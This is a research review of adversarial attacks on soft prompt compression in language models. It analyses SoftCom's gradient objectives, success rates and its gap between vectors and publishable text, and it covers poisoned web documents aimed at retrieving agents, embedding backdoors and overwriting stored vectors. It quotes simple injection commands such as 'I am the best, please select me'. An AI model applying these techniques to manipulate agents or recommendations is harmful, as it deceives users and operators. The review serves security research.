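# Adversarial perturbations on compressed soft prompts in large language models

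## How a long prompt is compressed into a few vectors

Soft prompt compression shortens the input to a large language model. A compressor, usually an adapted copy of a language model, turns a long text into a short series of vectors (lists of numbers), which the answering model takes as input in place of the text. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate, usually small, change to a model's input that pushes the model towards a wrong answer or one the attacker has chosen. People and filters inspect words, but the answering model works from numbers that no person can read, so a change in the numbers might change the answer while the words still look normal. Research on this is recent and scarce. Most of the direct measurements come from *CompressionAttack* (2025), by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, and much of the rest has to be inferred from experiments on uncompressed prompts.

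### From text to embeddings

A prompt is all the input a language model receives, which may include instructions, earlier conversation and documents as well as the user's question. A program called a tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model then looks up each number in a table, where the token's row is its embedding, a list of roughly two to four thousand numbers in the mid-sized models common in this research. After the look-up, the model no longer uses the text. Its layers transform the embeddings, with each position drawing information from earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the input and runs the model again, building the answer one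 token at a time.

Words enter a model only through the look-up table, but a program can skip the table and give the model vectors directly. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for an open-source program that serves language models, says these vectors need not match any entry in the model's vocabulary. Soft prompt tuning, a method from 2021, relies on this. Researchers place a handful of new vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the ordinary input. They freeze the model and adjust only the soft prompt until the model does a given task well. They make these adjustments using gradients, which give, for every number in a vector, the direction in which a small change would improve the result. Attacks on embeddings also use gradients, but for a different goal.

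A soft prompt need not resemble words, but one can still translate it into text by nearest-token rounding, which replaces each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the resulting text can be unrelated to what the prompt does. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks while also training the vectors to round to a text chosen in advance, such as a random sentence or the definition of an unrelated task. Averaged over 62 such texts, the rounded wording overlapped with the chosen text by 94% or more on four of the five tasks, and accuracy fell by at most 2.3% relative to prompts trained without the constraint. A soft prompt that classifies film reviews can therefore round to instructions for an unrelated task. The study used task prompts rather than compressed documents, but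 compressed vectors enter the model in the same way and are difficult to interpret for the same reason.

A vector can also hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 conveys at most log₂(128,256) ≈ 17 bits. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, in theory enough for about 1,931 tokens, as *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates. In the paper's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B regenerated up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector. Its vectors have 4,096 numbers and a theoretical limit of roughly 3,860 tokens, so it reached about 40% of that limit.

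### Hard and soft compression

Long prompts are slow and expensive to process, and unnecessary text can distract a model from the relevant parts. Hard prompt compression shortens the prompt but keeps it as text. LLMLingua, a widely used tool, uses a language model to score how predictable each token is, then deletes the predictable ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues, full sentences about a phone's light titanium design and powerful chip shrink to little more than "sleek, lightweight titanium, A18 Pro chip". The compressed prompt is less grammatical, but a person can still read it, a filter can scan it, and any language model can process it.

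Soft prompt compression replaces the words of a particular text with a soft prompt that represents it. This allows much higher compression ratios (the number of original tokens divided by the number of vectors) than methods that keep words. The system in *FlexComp* (2026) supports many ratios with a single model, up to 510 tokens per vector. The overview *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) identifies the drawbacks as reduced interpretability and portability. Portability suffers because the compressor learns to produce vectors that suit a specific model. In *LatentPress*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to train a separate compressor for each model that would use its output.

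### ICAE, AutoCompressors and xRAG

An early form of soft compression, by Wingate and colleagues in 2022, ran a new optimisation for every text to find vectors that led the model to the same predictions as the text itself. Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* that nothing learned on one text helped with the next. Later compressors are trained once and then compress any text without a new search.

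*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the In-context Autoencoder, or ICAE. It consists of a compressor and a backend model, which reads the compressed prompt and answers. The backend model is an ordinary language model with frozen weights. The compressor is a copy of that model with a small trainable add-on called LoRA, which increases the number of parameters by about 1%. To compress a text of 512 tokens, ICAE appends 128 "memory tokens" to its end and runs the whole sequence through the compressor. Because the memory tokens come last, attention lets each of them gather information from the entire text. The output vectors at those 128 positions are called memory slots. ICAE passes only these slots to the backend model, followed by the user's question. The compression ratio is 512/128, or 4.

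The slots are useful only because of how the compressor is trained. In the first stage, the frozen backend model has to restore the original text from the slots alone. Training maximises P(c | m₁, …, m_k; Θ), where c is the text, m₁ to m_k are the slots and Θ is the frozen weights; only the add-on and the embeddings of the memory tokens change. In a parallel task, the model has to continue the text instead of restoring it. The second stage uses 240,000 examples, each with a text, a prompt about it and a good response, so that the slots support answering as well as recitation. In use, the backend model answers directly from the slots. Ge and colleagues describe restoration as a training task and a test, although a comparison table by Xu and colleagues lists ICAE among the methods that turn vectors back into text before answering. The difference matters for security because a filter could check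 the text again if the system rebuilt it.

AutoCompressors (Chevalier et al.) use one model both to compress text and to read the compressed version. The model processes a long document in segments of, for example, 2,048 tokens. It reads the first segment with 50 summary tokens appended, and its outputs at those 50 positions become the segment's summary vectors. It then reads the second segment with these vectors in front as a soft prompt and produces 50 more, which reflect both the second segment and the summary of the first. AutoCompressors keep the summary vectors from every segment, whereas an earlier design, the Recurrent Memory Transformer, passed on only the latest summary. After three full segments, 150 vectors stand in for 6,144 tokens, or about 40 tokens per vector.

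During training the model predicts each next token of a segment from the tokens before it and from all earlier summary vectors:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(xₜⁱ | x₁ⁱ, …, xₜ₋₁ⁱ, σ₍<ᵢ₎)

Here xₜⁱ is token t of segment i, σ₍<ᵢ₎ is the chain of summaries from the segments before it, and N is the total number of tokens. The loss L falls when the summaries help the model predict later text, so training rewards keeping information that is useful for prediction but does not directly reward preserving exact wording. Because the model uses earlier summaries to produce later ones, any distortion of an early summary, including one caused by an attack, also enters the input for the later ones.

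*xRAG* (2024) compresses each document into a single vector. It builds on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and adds the best match to the prompt. For this search, a separate retrieval model computes and stores one vector per document in advance. xRAG reuses that vector and trains only a small network, the projector, to map it into the backend model's embedding space. In the paper's tests, the retrieved documents averaged 175.1 tokens. With Mistral-7B, the average score over a set of knowledge tasks was 36.54 without any document, 43.63 with the full text and 42.46 with the single vector. The gap between text and vector was wider on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several passages, with scores of 38.79 and 34.05 respectively.

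### What the vectors lose without any attack

Much of the ordinary loss is mild. Ge and colleagues measured it with perplexity, which filters also use to flag odd wording in prompts. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. It is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)), the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 9 corresponds to a choice among nine equally likely tokens. When the backend model continued a text, its perplexity was 9.01 with 512 tokens of original context and 9.50 with 128 memory slots. When it restored a text, it made slips like those a person makes from memory, such as writing "The experimental evidence proves" for "The results prove".

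ICAE restored normal passages almost perfectly but failed on random tokens, which the model could not predict. It scored 99.3 and 0.2 respectively on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100. The compressor evidently relies on what the model has already learned about language and stores the rest. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, found a milder form of this weakness in gist tokens, a related family of methods that mostly stores a model's internal attention states instead of input vectors. They inserted an extra sentence into a document and later asked the model about it. At a compression ratio of 8, the model recalled a word from that sentence in 50.7% of cases when the sentence matched the document's subject, and in 35.8% when it was about an unrelated "Mr. Tree". The difference nearly disappeared at a ratio of 4.

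Compression harms the recall of exact details most. Deng and colleagues trained a full-sized language model to recover the original tokens from gist tokens, and it recovered 77.3% of them at a compression ratio of 4 and 10.0% at a ratio of 32. On tests of precise recall, an uncompressed model scored 93.9. At a ratio of 4, the best compressed design scored 40.6, and the design that follows AutoCompressors scored 11.2. The losses were much smaller on summaries and on questions about a document's general meaning.

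xRAG performs worse on longer, noisier contexts than its own paper suggests. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) tested it on such contexts with Mistral-7B. On HotpotQA, the model answered 66.4% of questions correctly with the full text, 29.7% with the xRAG vector and 27.6% with no context. With LLMLingua, a hard compressor, it scored 30.6%. Removing the irrelevant paragraphs raised the LLMLingua score to 69.6%, but the xRAG score to only 37.4%. The researchers also prompted the model to write out what the vector contained, and only about a quarter of the original names, numbers and other entities reappeared. Training explains some of this loss, since a version of xRAG trained to handle one vector per sentence preserved about half. The study covers one soft method and one backend model, and xRAG is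 an extreme case, so these figures should not be taken as typical of ICAE at a ratio of 4.

A vector from which a model can perfectly reconstruct a passage can still disrupt that model on other tasks, so good reconstruction does not guarantee good behaviour either. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised single vectors until a model could regenerate a passage from them without error. When they put such a vector in front of ordinary test questions, multiple-choice accuracy dropped even though the original passage was still in the prompt. When the model had to write its answers freely, its performance collapsed almost entirely. The vector steered the model into reciting and carried little that it could use for anything else. This result concerns vectors fitted to one passage at a time, not trained compressors.

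Developers are still trying to reduce these losses. LatentPress, from September 2026, leaves the user's messages in a conversation uncompressed and pools only the assistant's longer turns. On a test of memory for past conversations, Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.504 at a compression ratio of 7.7, against 0.490 for the uncompressed evidence and 0.452 for ICAE at a ratio of about 4. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) extended soft compression to agents, which are language models that call tools such as web search over many steps. Their system, Coca-Cola, turns each search result into a few vectors and is trained to make the agent's next action match the one it would have taken after reading the full text. It cut token use by 70% to 89% and improved the answers. With this system, text from the open web, which anyone can write, reaches the agent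 only as vectors.

### Where an attacker could act

The path from text to answer offers three openings, and they demand very different access.

The text before compression is the easiest target to reach. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who uploads web pages, PDF files or tool descriptions and waits for an agent to retrieve them. The attacker needs no access to any model, although knowing the compressor helps in choosing the words. They can only change real characters, so any change is visible to a person or program that inspects only the text.

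The next point of attack is the input embeddings, the vectors that the look-up table produces and the compressor reads. Here an attacker can shift each number slightly instead of having to swap whole tokens. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) defines such an embedding-space attack for ordinary, uncompressed models: the weights stay frozen, and the attacker searches for input vectors that produce a chosen output. SoftCom, the part of *CompressionAttack* aimed at soft compressors, also works on the input embeddings. These attacks require direct access to the embeddings, and someone who only writes a web page cannot set the embeddings that another person's computer derives from it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that commercial models behind an interface usually accept only natural language, and it associates embedding attacks with open-source models, where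 the attacker has full access.

There are ways around that obstacle. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attacker who downloads an open model, replaces the embedding of a single token and shares the altered file. The model behaves normally until that token appears in a prompt. A compressor distributed as a file also has an embedding table, so the same attack is conceivable there, though the paper concerns ordinary models. A server can also be set up to accept vectors directly, which vLLM offers as an option. Its documentation page warns operators to enable the option only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. The page does not cover vectors that have the right shape but hostile content.

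The third opening is the compressed vectors themselves, once the compressor has written them. AutoCompressors can compute summary vectors ahead of time and store them for reuse, and xRAG uses a stored collection of about 37 million vectors, one per passage. Someone who can write to that storage, or to the channel between compressor and backend model, could replace the vectors without changing the source documents. The closest experiments are on the key-value cache, which holds a model's internal attention states while it generates text. The attack in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) overwrites part of this cache with states from a different topic, which steers the conversation without changing the visible prompt. *HijackKV* (2026) points out that attacks of this type need system-level access. The same limitation applies to stored soft prompts, but a soft prompt is small, portable and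 made for reuse, so more people may handle it than handle a cache.

### How experiments measure an attack

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. An attack on a system that compresses prompts can combine the two settings, because the compressor and the backend model may be different programs. *CompressionAttack* treats the backend model as a black box throughout, but SoftCom has white-box access to the compressor. An attack transfers if it is built on one model or compressor and succeeds against another. Attackers without access to the real target depend on transfer because they have to develop their attack on a substitute.

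The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack produces the outcome that the study defines as success, so it depends heavily on that definition. Liu and colleagues define success in three ways. In product recommendation, a promotion attack succeeds when the model switches from another product to the attacker's, and a degradation attack succeeds when the model no longer picks the product it originally preferred. In question answering, an attack succeeds when the answer differs from the correct one, which also counts every mistake that compression causes on its own. With no attack, the success rate in question answering was 0.16 for ICAE and 0.37 for AutoCompressors, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 in product recommendation. A reported rate of 0.50 for question answering with AutoCompressors would therefore be only 0.13 higher than the rate without an attack.

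## Experiments that attack soft prompt compressors directly

SoftCom appears to be the only published attack designed for soft prompt compressors. Liu and colleagues tested it on ICAE and AutoCompressors. With SoftCom's changes in the input, the backend model answered most questions wrongly and usually dropped the product it had preferred. Attempts to make the model choose one particular product failed more often than they worked. SoftCom searches for its changes among vectors, but the attacker in the paper's scenario publishes text, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to someone who can only edit a web page.

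### The objective

A gradient-based attack needs a loss to minimise, and one option is to compute it from the probability of the answer the attacker wants. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* does this for uncompressed prompts. The attacker adds k random vectors to the input embeddings and adjusts them to minimise −log p(t* | e′), where t* is the output the attacker wants and e′ is the input with the added vectors. Each adjustment requires gradients through the model that produces the answer.

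SoftCom works one step earlier, on the compressed vectors. Let E′ be the altered input embeddings, f the compressor and h = f(E′) the compressed vectors. In the targeted form of the attack, the attacker also chooses a target text and compresses it, which gives h_target. SoftCom then minimises

L_target = −cos(h, h_target)

The cosine of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It compares their directions and ignores their lengths: it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Minimising L_target turns the compressed vectors of the original document towards those of the target text. The untargeted form needs no target text and minimises

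L_nontarget = cos(h, h_base)

where h_base stands for the compressed vectors of the unaltered text. This turns the vectors away from their original direction.

Turning the vectors towards a target should be harder than turning them away from h_base, since many directions lead away from h_base. The compressor produces h_target from a real text, so the backend model should respond to vectors close to h_target roughly as it would to that text. Some directions away from h_base may lead to vectors unlike any the compressor produces for real documents, and the backend model's response to those is hard to predict. Neither formula includes the backend model's answer, so SoftCom relies on the answer changing when the vectors move.

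### Suffixes, token mixtures and noise

With no limit on the changes, the search could replace the whole input. SoftCom's three variants differ in what they may change and how they limit those changes.

The suffix variant leaves the original embeddings alone and appends new vectors after them. Each new vector is a weighted average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary:

E_suffix = Softmax(Z) · W

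W is the model's look-up table, and Z holds an adjustable score for every vocabulary token at every new position. Softmax turns the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to 1. If one token has nearly all the weight, the vector is practically that token's embedding. If one token has a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, the vector lies between their embeddings.

Liu and colleagues apply the same construction to the document itself in a variant they call editing via token logits. Here a mixture of vocabulary embeddings replaces each original token, and the length of the input stays the same. A penalty is meant to keep the mixtures close to the original text:

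L_edit = λ · KL(Softmax(Z) ‖ O)

O gives each original token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. As written, this penalty is always infinite, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability and the divergence is infinite if O gives any of those tokens zero. An implementation must therefore use a modified form, such as one in which O assigns a tiny probability to every other token. How strongly the penalty discourages changes to the text depends on that modification.

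The noise variant adds a small adjustable vector to each input embedding, so E′ = E₀ + Δ, where E₀ is the original. Its full objective is

L = L_target or L_nontarget + α‖Δ‖² + β · KL(p(y | x, E₀) ‖ p(y | x, E′))

The α term grows with the size of the noise. The β term compares the model's output probabilities before and after the change, where x is the original text. Liu and colleagues include the β term to keep the output coherent, even though it seems to work against an attacker who wants a different answer. The weights α and β set the balance between the attack's effect and these two restraints.

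The noise variant gives an attacker far more freedom than rewriting does. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the base models in these experiments, use 4,096 numbers per embedding, so an attacker can adjust 819,200 numbers in a 200-token passage.

### Success rates

Liu and colleagues attacked an ICAE compressor built on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and an AutoCompressors model fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B. They did not use larger backend models because they wanted to keep the configurations in which the compressors had been trained. The questions came from SQuAD, which pairs Wikipedia passages with questions about them. The attack altered only the passage.

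The product recommendation experiment used 200 test inputs, half about consumer and industrial products and half about software tools for agents. Each input contained five descriptions, which GPT-4o-mini wrote based on real ones from websites. Every description was longer than 200 words, so the compressor processed more than a thousand words before the backend model received a general question such as "Which product is the best?". The promotion attack altered the description of a product that the model had not chosen, and the degradation attack altered the description of the one it had chosen.

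| Attack success rate | ICAE | AutoCompressors |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, no attack | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Question answering, suffix | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Question answering, token editing | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Product recommendation, no attack | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Promotion, suffix | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Promotion, token editing | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Degradation, suffix | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Degradation, token editing | 0.96 | 0.83 |

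The rows for token editing do not separate token mixtures from noise. In question answering, editing the document's own tokens was more effective than adding a suffix, by 0.13 on ICAE and 0.09 on AutoCompressors. In product recommendation, the difference was small or absent, except for promotion on ICAE.

### Promotion and degradation

SoftCom's average success rate was 0.65 in product recommendation and 0.87 in question answering. The 0.65 combines two attacks with very different averages, 0.40 for promotion and 0.89 for degradation.

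Some of this gap comes from how the study counts success. With five products in each input, a model that picked one at random would choose the attacker's product in 20% of cases and drop its earlier favourite in 80%. An attack that merely scrambled the compressed vectors could therefore reach a degradation rate of about 0.80 without containing any information about the favourite. SoftCom's degradation rates on AutoCompressors were 0.80 and 0.83, which shows that the attack disrupted the choice but is not evidence that it made the favourite look worse. Random choice is only a rough baseline, because a model given scrambled vectors may still prefer certain products, such as the first in a list.

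ICAE's rate of 0.96 is clearly above 0.80, but empty outputs may have contributed to it. Liu and colleagues report that Mistral-7B, the backend model for ICAE, sometimes ended its answer before writing a word. They suspect that the compressed input gave it too weak a signal to continue. Adding a direct question at the end of the prompt, such as "Which product will you recommend?", made empty outputs less common but did not eliminate them. An empty output names no product, so it would count as a successful degradation attack, and in question answering it would count as a wrong answer. Counting empty outputs with and without an attack would show how much they affect the results.

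Promotion is better evidence that SoftCom can steer a model, because an empty or random answer doesn't reliably produce the attacker's product. Promotion succeeded at rates of 0.35 to 0.46, about twice the 0.20 expected from random choice and about four times the rates without an attack. Even under these favourable conditions, a vendor using SoftCom would fail in more than half of all attempts.

### Subtracting the errors that compression causes

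Because the success rate in question answering includes the compressor's own errors, the highest rate in the study, 0.98 for token editing on AutoCompressors, has to be set against 0.37 without an attack. The attack accounts for the difference:

0.98 − 0.37 = 0.61

The same calculation for ICAE gives 0.86 − 0.16 = 0.70, so the attack added more errors on ICAE than on AutoCompressors, even though AutoCompressors looked more vulnerable at first. For the suffix variant, the difference is also larger on ICAE (0.57) than on AutoCompressors (0.52).

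Subtraction has its own drawback, because an attack can only spoil answers that would otherwise have been right. AutoCompressors left 63% of the answers intact and ICAE 84%, so there were fewer to spoil on AutoCompressors. If the questions that went wrong without an attack also went wrong with it, token editing spoiled 0.61/0.63, or about 97%, of the remaining correct answers on AutoCompressors and 0.70/0.84, or about 83%, on ICAE. By that measure, AutoCompressors is more vulnerable. Both calculations are legitimate. Subtraction measures how many extra errors a user would see, while division measures how likely the attack is to ruin a correct answer. SoftCom has a large effect by either measure, so ordinary compression loss cannot explain the question-answering results.

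### Comparison with simpler attacks

Liu and colleagues compared SoftCom with four methods that only insert or alter text. The first changed characters at random. The second added a plain command such as "I am the best, please select me". The third placed special characters before such a command, and the fourth told the model to ignore what came earlier. In question answering, the error rate on ICAE was 0.16 without an attack, and none of the four raised it above 0.18. On AutoCompressors, the command alone raised the error rate from 0.37 to 0.44, and the version with special characters raised it to 0.47. In product recommendation, none of the four exceeded 0.11.

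The large contrast with SoftCom has more than one possible cause. SoftCom uses gradients to optimise its changes for each input and can use vectors that match no token, whereas the simpler methods do neither. A comparison with random noise of the same size on the input embeddings would have been informative. If the noise caused nearly as many errors, the compressor would be fragile and SoftCom's choice of direction would matter little. An attack that used gradients to choose real tokens would have isolated the advantage of working with vectors. Liu and colleagues mention such attacks among earlier work but do not include one in the four methods they compare.

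SoftCom also runs quickly. On a single NVIDIA L40S graphics processor, 100 rounds of optimisation on ICAE took 11 seconds for a suffix and 12 for token editing. On AutoCompressors, they took 25 and 26 seconds respectively. Even at the slowest of these speeds, an attacker could process 200 documents one after another in less than an hour and a half. Computing time is therefore a minor obstacle compared with getting access to the compressor's weights and finding a way to deliver the altered text.

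### How far the compressed vectors move

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the method one at a time, to measure how much the penalties weaken the attack. They used the noise variant on AutoCompressors in question answering.

| Objective | Attack success rate | Cosine | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 94.3% | −0.50 | 21.7 |
| Without the penalty on noise size | 97.5% | −0.49 | 41.8 |
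| Without the penalty on output change | 93.7% | −0.53 | 34.5 |
| Neither penalty | 98.6% | −0.71 | 58.4 |

The penalties cut perplexity by more than half and reduced the success rate by only 4.3 percentage points, so the attacker gives up little by using them. In the ablation, the noise variant reached 94.3% with both penalties. The main table lists 98% for token editing on the same compressor and task, and this higher figure probably comes from token mixtures or from a run with weaker penalties.

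Liu and colleagues describe the cosine as a measure of how far the compressed vectors deviate from the original ones. A value of −0.50 corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees. Two random vectors with thousands of numbers each almost always have a cosine close to 0, so the attacked vectors point partly in the opposite direction from the originals rather than being merely unrelated to them. On this reading, input noise limited by a penalty drastically changes the output.

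The table allows a second reading. It labels the main part of the objective L_target, which is a negative cosine. If the column contained values of that loss, −0.50 would mean a similarity of 0.50 to the target text's vectors. The paper's description supports the first reading, but its discussion credits the full objective with "high cosine similarity", which conflicts with both the figure of −0.50 and the stated aim of lowering the similarity.

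Every row of the ablation has a large displacement and a success rate above 93%, so the experiment does not show the smallest displacement that changes answers. An attacker who wants to avoid checks on the compressed vectors would need a much smaller displacement, and the success rate at that size is unknown.

### From vectors back to text

In the paper's threat model (its assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do), the attacker publishes text but trains no models and cannot access the training data of the compressor or the backend model. This scenario fits HardCom, the paper's attack on hard compressors, which edits characters and words. SoftCom instead searches for vectors, which in all three variants may not match the embeddings of any real tokens.

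To publish such an attack, someone would have to convert every altered vector into a token. The natural choice is the token with the largest weight in a mixture, or the token nearest to a vector with added noise. Either conversion can erase the attack. Suppose the mixture at one position gives the original word a weight of 0.6 and spreads the remaining 0.4 over other words. The altered vector may affect the compressor strongly, but conversion restores the original word. Likewise, rounding to the nearest token removes any noise that leaves a vector closest to its original token. The penalties on large changes make such erasure more likely.

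If the changes are large enough to produce different tokens, the attack leaves visible traces in the text. It may also weaken, because the compressor now reads the exact embedding of each new token instead of the optimised vector, and a tokenizer may split the published string differently from the token sequence the attacker intended. A penalty on the size of Δ does not solve these problems, because it restricts only the numerical distance from the original embeddings. Liu and colleagues write that it preserves "surface fluency and syntactic naturalness", but fluency depends on the words that result from the conversion.

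The paper describes no conversion step, but some text version of SoftCom's prompts must have existed, because they also went through text checks, with GPT-2 measuring perplexity and GPT-4o-mini judging how natural the wording was. One example in the appendix, a passage about a Super Bowl halftime show, looks like the product of a conversion. In it, "rock group Coldplay" has become "rock groupTo" and "Bruno Mars" has become "Errorf Mars", and the model then names the performers as "To gram". These fragments look more like tokens selected by a numerical search than like HardCom's misspellings and synonyms, although the example isn't labeled with the attack that produced it. If it did come from SoftCom, at least one attack survived conversion, and it left errors that an attentive reader would notice.

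It is also unclear whether the success rates were measured with the vectors or with text converted from them. If they were measured with the vectors, they apply to an attacker who can change the input embeddings directly, and are probably too high for one who can only publish text. A simple experiment would settle this by converting the vectors to words, running the words through the ordinary tokenizer and compressor, and counting the successes again.

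Product recommendation raises a further difficulty, because a vendor who publishes one description does not know which four others an agent will retrieve alongside it, or in what order. SoftCom compares the compressed vectors of the whole input, which contains all five descriptions, and its optimisation, as Liu and colleagues formulate it, starts from a known context. An attack that works among unknown competitors would need to succeed across many possible inputs at once, a harder problem than the one SoftCom solves.

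### Access to the backend model

Liu and colleagues claim to attack the backend model as a black box, but SoftCom needs access to the compressor, which in both systems they tested gives an attacker substantial access to the backend model.

AutoCompressors use the same model as compressor and backend, so anyone who can compute gradients through the compressor can also compute them through the backend. ICAE's compressor is the backend model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with a LoRA adapter added, so an attacker who has the compressor can remove the adapter to recover the backend. Anyone can also download Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 directly.

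The β term in the noise variant's objective formally requires more than black-box access. Computing it takes the model's output probabilities before and after the change, and a gradient search must also track how those probabilities respond to the noise. Final answers alone do not provide this information. However, the attack still works without the term. In the ablation, the success rate was 93.7% when Liu and colleagues removed it and 98.6% when they removed both penalties. Their claim therefore holds in the narrow sense that SoftCom can spoil answers without using the backend model's internals, but the experiments do not include a backend model whose internals the attacker could not access.

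Such a case may be rare in soft compression, because each compressor suits only a specific model. *IterCOMP* (2026), a study of hard compression for multi-step questions, describes restricted access to model internals, as with commercial interfaces, as a significant obstacle to using soft prompts. An operator of a soft compressor will therefore usually run an open model, and an attacker who has the compressor can often work out which one. If an operator trained a compressor privately and kept it secret, the attacker would lack the compressor as well and would depend on transfer.

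### Differences between versions of the paper

Liu and colleagues posted the paper on 27 October 2025 and revised it on 7 and 17 November. SoftCom's success rates have the same ranges in the last version as in an earlier one. The error rate for AutoCompressors without an attack changed from 0.38 to 0.37, which changes the differences calculated above by 0.01.

The definition of success in question answering changed more. The earlier formula counts an answer as a success if it differs from the model's original answer, while the last version compares the answer with the correct one. Under the earlier formula, a run without an attack should score 0, unless the "original" answer came from the model without compression. The reported rates of 0.16 and 0.38 therefore fit the later definition better.

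The headline figures changed too. The earlier abstract gave maximum rates of 80% in question answering and 98% in product recommendation. Both are HardCom results, and SoftCom's maximum in question answering was 98%. The last version's abstract gives averages of up to 83% and 87% in the two tasks, while the body of the paper has 0.82 and 0.87. The 0.82 is HardCom's average in product recommendation, where SoftCom averaged 0.65, and the 0.87 is SoftCom's average in question answering. Reading both figures as results for attacks on soft compression therefore overestimates the product recommendation result by 17 or 18 percentage points.

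### Other attacks on compression

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the SoftCom experiments on ICAE and AutoCompressors. The same four researchers describe another attack, COMA, in a related text. *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports COMA's average over six compressors, which does not show the result for soft compression alone.

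Wang (2026), in *Out of Sight*, uses SoftCom as a comparison method and finds that it mainly increases semantic drift, the compressed version's departure from the original meaning. Wang's own system, CAPE, protects published text by inserting invisible characters, so that AI agents that copy the text without permission get a poor summary. Wang scores the damage partly by whether the compressed output is malformed, repetitive or cut short. Those criteria suit compressors that write text, so the comparison is weak evidence about compressors that produce vectors.

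CAPE avoids SoftCom's delivery problem. It also starts with gradients from a compressor that the text's writer can access, but it chooses only among real, invisible characters and then refines its choice by querying the target compressor. Every candidate is therefore a publishable string that doesn't have to be converted from vectors. In Wang's tests, CAPE increased information loss by up to 75.8% over the strongest competing method. A comparable attack on ICAE or AutoCompressors would have to search among publishable strings from the start and measure its success on the compressed vectors and answers those strings produce.

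## Experiments that separate the effect of compression from the model's own weakness

SoftCom spoils most of the answers that ICAE and AutoCompressors would otherwise get right, but compression may not be the cause. Altered embeddings can also mislead a language model that has no compressor, so the same changes might have fooled the backend model if it had read them directly. To find out, an experimenter has to run the same attacked input with and without the compressor. The model already had the weakness if the answer is wrong both times, and compression added the failure if the answer is wrong only with the compressor. Researchers have made this comparison for compressed images, but apparently not for soft prompts.

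### A paired test

The test also needs two runs on the clean input, because compression causes mistakes even without an attacker. For example, *AGORA* (2026) describes how compressors that delete predictable tokens tend to delete the ones that specify an agent's actions. Without a clean compressed run, an experimenter would blame the attack for these failures.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, base their measure on all four runs. They keep only the cases that the model gets right on the clean input both with and without compression. A compression-specific failure is a case from this group in which the attacked input still gets a right answer without compression but a wrong one with it. The compression-specific failure rate (CSFR) is the share of such failures in the group:

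CSFR = (right without compression and wrong with it, under attack) / (right in both clean runs)

Take 100 invented questions. On clean input, the model answers 90 correctly from the full text and 80 from the compressed version, and those 80 are all among the 90. The other 20 questions drop out. Under attack, the remaining 80 divide as follows:

| Answer without compression | Answer with compression | Questions |
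|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 36 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The CSFR is 24/80, or 30%. If the 20 excluded questions still go wrong with compression, counting every wrong answer gives the compressed system an attack success rate of 60% (24 + 16 + 20 = 60 errors). Subtracting the 20 errors it made before the attack leaves 40, but 16 of those questions also went wrong without compression.

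The CSFR doesn't count the four answers that were wrong without compression and right with it. A CSFR above zero therefore shows that compression causes some new failures, but the compressed system could still make fewer errors overall.

### Attacks on compressed images

Large vision-language models answer questions about images. An encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a visual token, a vector that the language model processes alongside the text. LLaVA-1.5, the main model in these experiments, uses 576 visual tokens per image. Most compressors score the tokens by importance and keep only the highest-scoring ones, for example the top 64.

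Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) showed how this selection can fail in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*. They added random noise to images and asked two models which objects were present. The noise reduced accuracy more with compression than without it, and the difference grew as the compressor kept fewer tokens. They then gave the compressor a noisy image but made it keep the tokens it would have chosen from the clean one. Accuracy returned almost to its clean level. The tokens in the noisy image were still largely usable, but the compressor had been choosing the wrong ones.

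Their Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) exploits this instability. It alters unimportant parts of the image so that their tokens rise in the ranking and displace the relevant ones, and it also corrupts the tokens that remain after compression. Zhang and colleagues measured a "compression sensitivity gap", which compares the damage with and without compression. The gap averaged 47.61% for CAA and 2.36% for earlier attacks.

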